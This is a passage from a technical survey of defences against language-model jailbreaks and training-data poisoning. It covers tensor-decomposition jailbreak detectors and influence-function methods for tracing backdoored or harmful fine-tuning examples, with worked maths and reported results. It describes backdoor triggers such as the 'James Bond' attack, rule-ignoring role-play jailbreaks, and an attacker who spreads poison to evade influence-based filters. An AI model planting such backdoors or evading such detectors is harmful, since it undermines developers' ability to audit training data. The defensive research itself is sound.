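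*CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) decomposes word co-occurrence counts, so it needs no language model. For each prompt, it builds a table of how often each pair of words occurs within a window of five words. It stacks the tables into a tensor indexed by word, word and prompt, and fits CP with ten components. The prompt factors give each prompt ten numbers, one per component, and the method uses these to classify the prompt by the labels of its nearest neighbours.

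The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The random forest used TF-IDF word weights.

| Prompt set | CoCoTen, 0.5% labelled | Random forest, 0.5% labelled | CoCoTen, 20% labelled | Random forest, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Classification | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak LLMs | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Prompts from both sources | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
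| WildJailbreak | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

CoCoTen beat the random forest only when very few prompts were labelled. On the first set, 0.5% is about seven labelled prompts. The random forest's scores there are close to what a classifier would get by putting every prompt in the same class, if F1 is averaged over two classes of equal size. With 20% of the labels, the random forest was better on every set, though sometimes only slightly. A fine-tuned BERT scored 0.95, 0.65, 0.94 and 0.76 on the four sets, but it took 16 minutes on one set and at least 20 on each of the others, while CoCoTen took less than a minute on each.

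Kadali and Papalexakis also ranked prompts by their distance from the centre of the prompt factors, without training a classifier. This ranking is the part of CoCoTen most like a poison detector's score. They show the three highest-ranked jailbreaks from one set but don't measure how well the ranking separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, the same researchers ran 240 prompts through GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and 400 through Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. One layer at a time, they arranged the activations in a tensor indexed by token, feature and prompt, fitted a CP decomposition, and trained standard classifiers on the prompt factors.

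With a random forest and the outputs of GPT-J's attention mechanism, F1 rose from 84.5% in layer 4 to 94.5% in layer 26. A linear classifier scored 77.1% in all six layers tested, so the result depended heavily on the classifier. In Mamba-2, F1 was highest in the middle layers, at up to 94.2%, and fell towards the end. A defender who used only the last layer, as most clustering methods do, would have missed the strongest signal. The paper reports no results for the same classifiers on activations shortened by a simpler method, so it doesn't show how much CP contributed.

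In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) extended this to eight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral with and without instruction tuning. They used 20 components throughout and again trained a classifier on the prompt factors for each layer. The classifiers achieved high F1 scores on all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt became separable in early layers. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, and did not include attacks that use an optimisation algorithm to find an effective string of characters.

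### From prompts to poisoned training examples

No published study appears to have applied tensor decomposition to poisoned training examples for a language model. A defender could try it with this procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
2. Record one activation per layer for every example.
3. Rescale the layers so that those with the largest values don't dominate the error.
4. Fit CP or PARAFAC2 from several random starts.
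5. Score each example by how unusual its factors are, and remove those with the highest scores.

The closest existing method is *TCAP* (2026), which cleans fine-tuning data for models that take both images and text. It also begins by fine-tuning on the suspect data, then measures how each example's attention is distributed in every layer and attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel within a layer). This gives an array indexed by example, layer and head, but *TCAP* does not decompose it. Instead, it selects the heads that seem most sensitive to poison, has each one vote on every example, and combines the votes using a statistical estimate of each head's reliability. CP could be run on the same array, and its layer and head profiles might replace the head-selection step.

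It is unknown whether a tensor with a layer index would work better than the best single layer. TEN-GUARD dropped the index, and the prompt detectors that use activations decompose each layer separately. The follow-up to TEN-GUARD kept the index, but its tensor contained weights instead of activations. If the poison and the ordinary topics have similar layer profiles, CP loses its main advantage over matrix methods.

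The prompt detectors also had an easier task in at least two ways. First, jailbreaks were common in their data (about a third of the original Jailbreak Classification set), while poisoned examples may be 1% of a training set or less. When poison is that rare, all 10 or 20 components of a decomposition may capture differences between ordinary tasks. Second, the detectors were trained on labelled jailbreaks. A defender without labels has to decide which component represents poison, and a score like the one in the worked example would be untested for that purpose.

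Jailbreaks also tend to look different from ordinary prompts, with long role-play scenarios and explicit orders to ignore the rules. A tensor with a token index needs every text to have the same number of tokens, so shorter prompts need padding, and a component could separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts partly by length. But a poisoned example may be an ordinary question with two extra words in it, and its clearest sign may be in the response, which the prompt detectors don't use.

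## Computing influence scores

An influence score estimates how the model's loss on a chosen query would change if the model had trained without a particular example. The defender picks the query, such as a prompt paired with the malicious response the model gave to it. Clustering and tensor decomposition instead find examples that differ from the rest, whether or not the difference affects what the trained model does.

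Removing a training example, retraining, and measuring the change in loss on a query shows the example's influence directly. Doing this for each of 5,000 examples takes 5,000 training runs. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimates all these changes from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

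### The effect of leaving one example out

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, and $g_q$ the gradient of the loss on the query, both at the trained parameters. If training has minimised the average loss over $N$ examples, the $g_i$ average to zero, because otherwise a small step could still lower that loss.

Leaving out example $i$ takes $g_i/N$ away from this average, so the parameters have to move by some amount $\Delta$ to reach the new minimum. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A small move $\Delta$ changes the average gradient by about $H\Delta$, which has to make up for the missing share:

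$$H\Delta-\frac{g_i}{N}\approx 0,\qquad \Delta\approx\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}g_i$$

The move changes the loss on the query by about $g_q^\top\Delta$. Since $N$ is the same for every example, the influence score leaves it out:

$$I(i,q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

In a model with one parameter, the estimate can be compared with the exact change. Let the loss on example $i$ be $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$, so that the best $\theta$ is the average of the $x_i$ and $H$ is 1. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the average is 1. Leaving out the 5 changes the average by -1, while the formula gives $(1-5)/5=-0.8$, which is 20% too small in magnitude. With 100 examples, the estimate would be 1% too small.

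A positive score means that leaving the example out would raise the loss on the query, so the example made the query's response more likely. If that response is malicious, the poisoned examples should have high positive scores. Grosse and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula because they calculate the effect of giving an example more weight. A defender who confused the two conventions would remove the examples that make the malicious response less likely. All scores below omit the minus sign.

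### Curvature and damping

The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Leaving out one example moves the parameters little in directions of high curvature, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 4 along the first and 1 along the second, so $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The query gradient is (1, 2), and there are two training examples:

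| Score | Poisoned example, gradient (0, 3) | Clean example, gradient (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 6 | 4 |
| With curvature | 6 | 1 |
| With curvature and damping of 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Cosine with curvature | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The plain dot product ignores curvature and gives the two examples fairly similar scores. Multiplying the clean example's gradient by $H^{-1}$ turns (4, 0) into (1, 0), so its score falls to 1. The poisoned example's gradient lies along the axis with curvature 1, so its score stays at 6.

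In a large network, many directions have a curvature of zero, and some have negative curvature if training stopped early, so $H^{-1}$ may not exist. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction and replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, the curvature has little effect on the scores. With $\lambda=100$, the scores are 0.059 and 0.038, and their ratio is nearly the same as that of the plain dot products.

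The cosine version divides the score by the lengths of both gradients, so an example can't rank first just because its gradient is large. To include curvature, the method first divides each coordinate of both gradients by the square root of that coordinate's curvature. A clean example with gradient (40, 0) would score 10 with curvature, more than the poisoned example, but its cosine would still be 0.24. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) normalise their scores for this reason in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*.

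Normalising can also give too much weight to very short texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that had taught a model particular facts, and found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, because a single name makes up much of the gradient of such a short text.

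### EK-FAC

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. EK-FAC, short for "eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature", replaces it with something manageable. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set out the approximations:

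1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. For a language model's usual loss, it is the average of $gg^\top$ over the training inputs, where $g$ is the gradient for a response sampled from the model's own predictions.
2. Ignore any curvature that links parameters in different layers.
3. Within each layer, summarise the curvature by two small matrices. $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ for the layer's inputs $a$, and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ for the gradients $\delta$ at its outputs.
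4. Find the main directions of $A$ and $S$, and measure the average squared gradient along each combination of them.
5. Add damping and invert.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million. The older K-FAC uses only these two matrices, which amounts to assuming that large inputs and large output gradients don't tend to occur together. If $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ are both 1 for one example and both 3 for another, K-FAC uses the product of their averages, which is 4, and step 4 replaces it with the average of their product, which is 5.

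Fitting EK-FAC takes two passes over the training data. The defender then multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature once and takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method, and much faster. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) applied EK-FAC to the "James Bond" attack.

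Storing the training gradients for later queries is harder. Heo and colleagues estimate that a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, so 5,000 examples would need 80 TB. Their method keeps a limited number of well-chosen coordinates and stores only the sign of each, plus one scale per layer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this shrinks each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB.

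Using fewer layers also saves space. *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, a 2025 comparison of layers, found that the middle attention layers often gave more reliable influence estimates than the first embedding layers.

### DataInf, TracIn, TRAK and LESS

DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant for LoRA adapters, whose gradients are much shorter than the full model's. It approximates the curvature by the average of $g_jg_j^\top$ over the training examples, plus damping. Inverting this average is expensive, but each term has a simple inverse, so DataInf averages the inverses instead:

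$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_j g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_j\Big(I-\frac{g_jg_j^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\Big)$$

The right-hand side requires only dot products between gradients. For a single parameter with gradients 1 and 3 and damping of 1, the exact inverse is 0.17 and DataInf gives 0.30. With damping of 100, the two differ by less than 0.2%, but the curvature then hardly affects the scores.

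TracIn uses no curvature. If training takes a step on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters move by $-\eta g_i$, which lowers the loss on the query by about $\eta\,g_q^\top g_i$. The version in K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, adds this up over saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,g_q(\theta_k)^\top g_i(\theta_k)$$

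If the dot products at two checkpoints are 6 and 2, and the learning rates are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.1 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.7. Early checkpoints may be particularly useful for detecting poison, because the gradients of poisoned examples shrink once the model has learned them.

TracIn ignores how later training changes an example's effect. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller formula that multiplies the effect by $I-\eta_tH_t$ for every later step $t$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step would leave 90% of the effect, and 12% would remain after 20 steps. Both formulas also assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient and carries momentum from one step to the next.

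TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to a few thousand numbers. This roughly preserves dot products and makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. However, projecting to $k$ numbers adds a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to a cosine, or 0.011 for 8,192 numbers, which could hide a weak similarity. TRAK also weights each example by how far the model is from predicting it correctly, and averages the scores over several models trained on different random subsets of the training data.

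Xia and colleagues designed LESS in 2024 to select useful fine-tuning data, but researchers can use the same calculation to look for harmful data. LESS briefly trains a LoRA adapter and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it rescales each training example's gradient as the Adam optimiser would, reduces its dimension by random projection, and computes its cosine similarity with the average gradient of the queries. It then sums each example's similarities across checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, so short responses don't score higher just because their gradients tend to be larger when the loss is averaged over tokens.

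| Method | Curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Approximated layer by layer | Two passes to fit the curvature, then one gradient per example |
| DataInf | Average of simple inverses | One gradient per example and many dot products |
| TracIn | None | One gradient per example at every checkpoint |
| TRAK | Computed from shortened gradients | Several training runs, with one gradient per example in each |
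| LESS | None, apart from Adam's rescaling | A short training run, then one gradient per example at every checkpoint |

### Self-influence

All the scores so far need a query. A defender who has seen no bad output can use each training example as its own query:

$$I(i,i)=g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

This self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had trained without it. It is high for examples that the model could not have predicted from the rest of the data, such as a scathing review with a positive label. In the two-parameter model, the poisoned example has a self-influence of 9 and the clean one 4. Without curvature, the order reverses, and the poisoned example scores 9 and the clean one 16. The cosine version cannot distinguish examples by self-influence because every example has a cosine of 1 with itself.

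A high self-influence shows only that an example is unusual, so a correct answer to a rare kind of question can score as high as a poisoned one. Poisoned examples also lower one another's scores, because when the training set contains many similar ones, the model can learn the planted behavior without any one of them. Suppose the clean examples' average squared gradient along the second axis is 1, and each poisoned example has gradient (0, 3). If the curvature is the average squared gradient, it equals $1+8e$ along that axis at a poison rate of $e$. Each poisoned example's self-influence is then $9/(1+8e)$, which is 8.3 at 1% poison, 5.0 at 10% and 1.8 at 50%.

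### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues explain that, for such a model, the damped score instead approximates how the final parameters would respond to a change in one example's weight if a penalty kept the parameters and the model's outputs close to their current values. That is a more local change than retraining from the start.

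The formula is also a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the change is small. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes it as a local analysis of changing the weight of the original example. In the one-parameter model, removing 10% of the examples at once would make the estimate 10% too small. The error can be much larger for language models, which are far less regular.

A defender predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their scores, as if each example acted separately. K and Søgaard describe a classifier in which removing either of two neighbouring examples hardly moves the boundary between the classes, but removing both moves it completely. Poisoned examples from a single attack are likely to behave similarly. In the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. With 300, leaving out any one would probably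 change almost nothing, although leaving out 200 would stop the attack. A perfectly accurate leave-one-out score could therefore be close to zero for every poisoned document. A cruder score that measures only the direction in which each example pushes the model may be more useful for detection.

### Comparisons with retraining

Two experiments from 2026 tested several methods against retraining. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 400 times on different subsets of its fine-tuning text. They summed the scores in each subset to predict the retrained model's loss on 50 test texts. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 512 short texts, then repeated each run 50 times, leaving out one text each time.

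The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual losses or changes in loss, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. MAGIC differentiates the query's loss back through every training step, and SOURCE approximates this by dividing training into a few segments. AdamW-influence, from Deng and colleagues, corrects for the optimiser. TrackStar computes cosines using curvature from shortened gradients.

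| Method | GPT-2, subsets | GPT-2, one text removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one text removed | OLMo-3-7B, one text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence | – | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

For the two larger models, AdamW-influence used only a random selection of gradient entries, because the full version ran out of memory.

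EK-FAC's two results for GPT-2 differ widely, probably in part because Liu and colleagues trained for only 16 steps at a low learning rate. Deng and colleagues found that errors in methods that follow the training run grow with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as the learning rate rose from 0.0000005 to 0.000006. Accounting for AdamW helped at every rate they tried; without it, the correlations at these two rates were 0.33 and 0.16.

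Like EK-FAC, MAGIC is a first-order estimate, and Quirke and colleagues added up both methods' scores as if the examples acted separately. MAGIC's correlation of 0.98 suggests that these two assumptions caused little error in their test, and that most of EK-FAC's error came from elsewhere, such as its approximation of the curvature. But that result is for random subsets of ordinary text and may not hold for a coordinated group of poisoned examples. EK-FAC's correlation of 0.26 also does not rule out detection, since poisoned examples may affect a triggered query far more than ordinary examples affect an ordinary one.

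MAGIC also works on larger models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 when random sets of 1% of the instruction data were removed for Google's Gemma-2B. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports a perfect ranking in all ten runs of a small fine-tuning experiment, but each check used only five subsets. The scores also depend on the order of the training data. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model to find the training tokens that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

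MAGIC requires a repeatable training run that the defender controls. Each query also needs its own backward pass through the whole run, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out. This much computation is a serious problem for thousands of queries, but less so for a defender investigating one bad output.

When models are too large to retrain many times, researchers often check influence scores indirectly. Heo and colleagues measured how well their compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. On GPT-2, this agreement predicted accuracy against retraining well, but agreement on the larger models doesn't establish whether EK-FAC itself was accurate there.

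Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, checked whether the highest-scoring training example came from the same class as the query. In tests on Llama-2-7B with ten kinds of sentence transformation, the classes matched 39% of the time for DataInf, 15% for LiSSA, 14% for plain dot products and 100% for comparing hidden states. On arithmetic problems, however, all four methods scored at least 98%.

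Li and colleagues argue that influence functions fail partly because damping makes the inverse curvature almost the same in every direction, which would explain why LiSSA did no better than plain dot products. Damping does have this effect in most directions in a large model, where the curvature is close to zero. But training gradients tend to lie in the few directions with high curvature, so the argument doesn't show that curvature is useless. They also observe that fine-tuning on harmful data changed the parameters no more than fine-tuning on harmless data, although only the harmful data undid the model's safety training. This is weaker evidence, because an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

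Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test in November 2026. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain grammatical feature, retrained the model, and kept only the test sentences that the retrained model could no longer handle. They then checked whether influence scores computed on the original model identified the removed sentences. To isolate the feature, they subtracted each training example's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct version.

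With the best method for each feature, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained phrases like "there are few", but only 30% contained reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". K-FAC was the most consistent method and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

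Results were also mixed in *DATE-LM*, where Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested influence methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler tools, such as a language model used as a classifier, sometimes did as well or better.

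## Flagging poisoned examples from influence scores

A poisoned example gets a high influence score only if the query brings out the behavior that the example taught. In the two-parameter model used earlier, the poisoned example has gradient (0, 3), so it scored 6 for a query with gradient (1, 2) but would score 0 for a query with gradient (4, 0). If the first query is a review that mentions James Bond and the second is an ordinary review, a defender who tries only ordinary reviews will miss the poison. Choosing the right query therefore depends on what the defender knows about the attack.

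### Tracing a known bad output

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed why the methods of the time often failed to trace an output back to the training data. They trained a classifier on 10,000 ordinary images of frogs and airplanes and 150 handwritten zeros, with the zeros in the same class as the airplanes. They looked for the training images that explained the classifier's answer for a new handwritten zero. These should have been the 150 zeros, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly.

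The zeros were easy to learn, so their losses soon became small, and so did their gradients. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 for a zero and 0.2 for a blurry airplane. The errors at the output are 0.02 and 0.8, so the airplane's gradient is 40 times as long if all else is equal. Now suppose the query's gradient has length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 to the zero's gradient and 0.1 to the airplane's. The dot products are 0.018 for the zero and 0.08 for the airplane, so the airplane ranks first even though its gradient is nearly orthogonal to the query's. Once a model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples also have small losses and gradients, so they can rank below unrelated examples in the same way.

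Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to use cosines instead of dot products. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS, for "gradient aggregated similarity":

$$\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\frac{g_q(\theta_k)^\top g_i(\theta_k)}{\lVert g_q(\theta_k)\rVert\,\lVert g_i(\theta_k)\rVert}$$

The improvement was measured with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at the ranks where poisoned examples appear. If three poisoned examples rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the AUPRC is 0.77. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the poison rate. Normalising raised the AUPRC in the test with the zeros by a factor of up to 25. In tests on actual attacks, GAS often found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one.

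Normalising has not been enough to flag backdoor examples in language-model training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* compares influence methods on two kinds of planted data: harmful examples that undo a model's safety training, and examples that create a backdoor. The table gives the range of AUPRC across Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. RepT is the paper's own method.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor |
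|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| DataInf | 0.02–0.14 | 0.04–0.07 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS, which uses cosine similarity, did far better than TracIn at finding harmful examples. On the backdoor, none of the older methods did much better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.05. The attack worked at least 99% of the time, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the low scores.

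RepT, short for "representation gradient tracing", differentiates the loss with respect to a hidden state instead of the parameters. For each example, it concatenates the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the gradient at the first token of the response, both taken from the same layer. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their concatenated vectors and the query's. For Llama-2-7B, each concatenated vector has only 8,192 numbers.

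The hidden state probably matters a great deal to RepT's results. If the query contains the trigger, its hidden state should resemble those of other prompts with the trigger, whatever their effect on training. In the sentence-transformation test by Li, Zhao and colleagues, comparing hidden states matched the right class every time. None of the six methods compared with RepT uses hidden states alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient half of RepT contributes. RepT may work more like a search for similar examples than an estimate of the effect of removing them. Such a search is still useful for finding poison if the defender has a prompt that contains the trigger.

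### Removing noise from the query

A bad response is a noisy query because most of its words have nothing to do with what makes it bad. Pan and colleagues encountered this problem with DABUF, their method for finding unsafe training data. When unsafe examples made up 0.23% of the data, using the model's raw harmful response as the query gave an AUPRC of 4.7%, about 20 times the chance level. DABUF's usual procedure reached 52.0%.

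For jailbreaks, DABUF first uses a moderation classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to pick out a small set of unsafe training examples. It then uses these as queries to find the rest. For gender bias, where the biased outputs are simpler, it uses the outputs directly as queries. Pan and colleagues report an AUPRC up to 7.5% higher than the best existing methods for jailbreaks and 44.1% higher for gender bias. The existing methods were mostly moderation classifiers.

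Starting with a classifier limits what DABUF can find. If the target output is a harmless-looking sentence or a link, a moderation classifier may flag none of the poisoned examples, and DABUF would then have only the noisy output to start from.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), a revised version of the paper, removes noise from the vectors that represent each text. It distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones, such as "the" or the words of a harmless fact. Suppose each neutral token has the vector (1, 0) and each critical token has (0, 1). An unsafe text with eight neutral tokens and two critical ones averages (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 1 with another such text and 0.97 with an entirely neutral text, so a little random variation could reverse the ranking. Removing the neutral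 direction changes the unsafe texts to (0, 0.2) and the neutral one to (0, 0), which makes them easy to tell apart.

*Concept Influence* (2026) deals with the same problem by replacing the query text with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. In tests on four data sets that can make a model misbehave, including insecure code and bad medical advice, filtering with this method had a larger effect on how "evil" Qwen2.5-7B became than filtering with the other attribution methods.

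Even with a clean query, harmless examples on the same topic can rank high. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with safe refusals of toxic requests added to the ordinary data. Influence methods did substantially worse when the refusals were included. A defender who removes the refusals along with the poison may make the model less safe.

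A simpler method may also be better if the defender can describe the behavior well enough to train a detector for it. In *probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire traced why a 7-billion-parameter model had begun to comply with harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Removing the examples the probe flagged reduced the behavior by 63%, more than gradient-based methods did, at a tenth of the cost once the probe was trained. Nobody had planted these examples, so the result may not hold for poison that an attacker has disguised.

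### Using clean documents as queries

Thota and Nilizadeh use clean documents with trusted summaries as queries. This can work because their attacks have no trigger. The attacker alters the summaries in the training data, and the trained model then writes distorted summaries of ordinary documents. A clean document is therefore a suitable query, which it usually wouldn't be for a backdoor. The procedure is:

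1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
2. Compute DataInf scores for each training example against the clean documents and average them.
3. Keep the 20% of examples with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.
4. Check the meaning of each remaining summary, and flag the example if it fails any check.

Each of the four attacks has its own check. A sentiment classifier looks for negative summaries of positive documents, or the reverse. A safety classifier looks for toxic summaries. A third model scores whether the document supports the summary, and a fourth check counts negative descriptions near mentions of different demographic groups. The influence scores don't depend on the kind of attack, but a poisoned summary of a kind the checks don't cover, such as one that advertises a product, could pass all four.

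Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six data sets. At a poison rate of 10%, the top-ranked 20% of examples contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. After the checks, precision was 86% to 96% and recall was 84% to 94%.

These recall figures are probably shares of the poisoned examples that reached the checks, not of all the poisoned examples. For BART-Large, an older summarisation model, the reported recall is 93%, but the top 20% contained only 86% of the examples with reversed sentiment. The checks can only remove examples from the top 20%, so recall over the whole training set can't exceed 86%. If the 93% covers only the poisoned examples that reached the checks, recall over the whole training set is 0.86 × 0.93, or 80%.

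The detection table covers only a poison rate of 10%, although the experiments used rates from 2.5% to 50%. The BART-Large figures can be used to estimate precision at other rates. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the top 20% would contain 860 poisoned examples and 1,140 clean ones. The checks would flag about 800 of those poisoned examples and 42 (3.7%) of those clean ones. The next table assumes that these shares stay the same at every poison rate.

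| Poison rate | Estimated precision of the top 20% | Estimated precision after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 53% |
| 2.5% | 11% | 75% |
| 5% | 22% | 87% |
| 10% | 43% | 95% (reported) |
| 20% | 86% | 99% |

If half the data is poisoned, the top 20% by influence score can contain at most 40% of the poison, so the share of poison caught can't stay the same. A defender who expects heavy poisoning would have to flag more than 20% of the data.

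The checks therefore account for much of the precision. If they wrongly flagged 3.7% of all clean examples, running them on the whole training set without influence scores would give a recall of 93% and a precision of 74%. Adding the influence scores would raise precision to 95% but lower recall to 80%. Thota and Nilizadeh don't test this estimate, because their baselines don't include the checks alone.

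One experiment tested an attacker who knows about the influence scores and spreads the poisoned examples evenly over high, medium and low influence. Precision fell from 89.2% to 84.6% and recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. If recall again counts only the examples that reached the checks, the full drop is larger than these figures show. With about a third of the poison in the top 20%, recall over the whole set would be roughly 25%. Low-influence poison should also do less damage, so spreading the examples this way may weaken the attack.

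### Looking for inputs under attack

A defender with neither a bad output nor a clean reference set can search for suspicious test inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework, FIT, computes influence scores for many test inputs and looks for any with unusually many highly influential training examples. An ordinary prediction usually has many weak influences and few strong ones, but an attacker has only a limited number of poisoned examples, so each must strongly influence the prediction on the target input. Once FIT finds a likely target, it removes the training examples with exceptionally high scores for that input.

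FIT needs no trusted data, but at least one of the test inputs must be a target. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, a target is an input that contains the trigger. A developer might find one in the logs of a deployed model, but would be unlikely to have one before release.

### Reversing the meaning of the test inputs

Li tries to detect the "James Bond" attack by comparing influence scores before and after changing the test inputs. Adding "Sorry, NOT" before a film review and "!!!" after it should reverse the review's sentiment. A clean training example that made the model's original answer more likely should now make that answer less likely, so the example's score should change sign. A poisoned example trains the model to answer "positive" regardless of the text, so its score should stay high. Li flags examples with strong scores that don't change sign.

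For a test with this single change, Li chose the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words. The method flagged 653 training examples, of which 23 were poisoned (3.5% precision). A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have chosen those test inputs, although the method is meant to need no knowledge of the attack.

Li then used six changes of three kinds: those to individual words, to the meaning of the whole text, and to its grammar or structure. The variance rule flags the examples whose scores vary most across the six. The voting rule flags examples that rank high for more than one kind of change. Li tested both rules on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisoned, with a small T5 model. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

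| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported accuracy | Examples flagged | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change | 3.5% | 100% | 6.7% | – | about 943 | 9% |
| Variance | 66% | 100% | 79.5% | 98.3% | 50 | 98.3% |
| Voting | 100% | 91% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 30 | 99.7% |
| Combined | 33% | 100% | 49.6% | 93.3% | 100 | 93.3% |

The single change did little better than chance, since flagging examples at random would give a precision of 3.3%, the share of examples that were poisoned. Its figures are also inconsistent, because a recall of 100% at this precision would mean flagging 94% of the data, but finding 23 of the 33 poisoned examples would be a recall of only 70%.

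The variance rule flagged 50 examples and caught all 33 poisoned ones, so its precision was 66%, the highest possible with 50 flags. Li describes the 50 as about 3% of the data, but they are 5%. Since the rule flags a fixed share of the examples, it would presumably flag 50 even if none were poisoned.

The voting rule has the best F1, but its accuracy of 95.0% is inconsistent with its error count. If it missed three poisoned examples and raised no false alarms, its accuracy should be 99.7%, whereas 95.0% means 50 errors.

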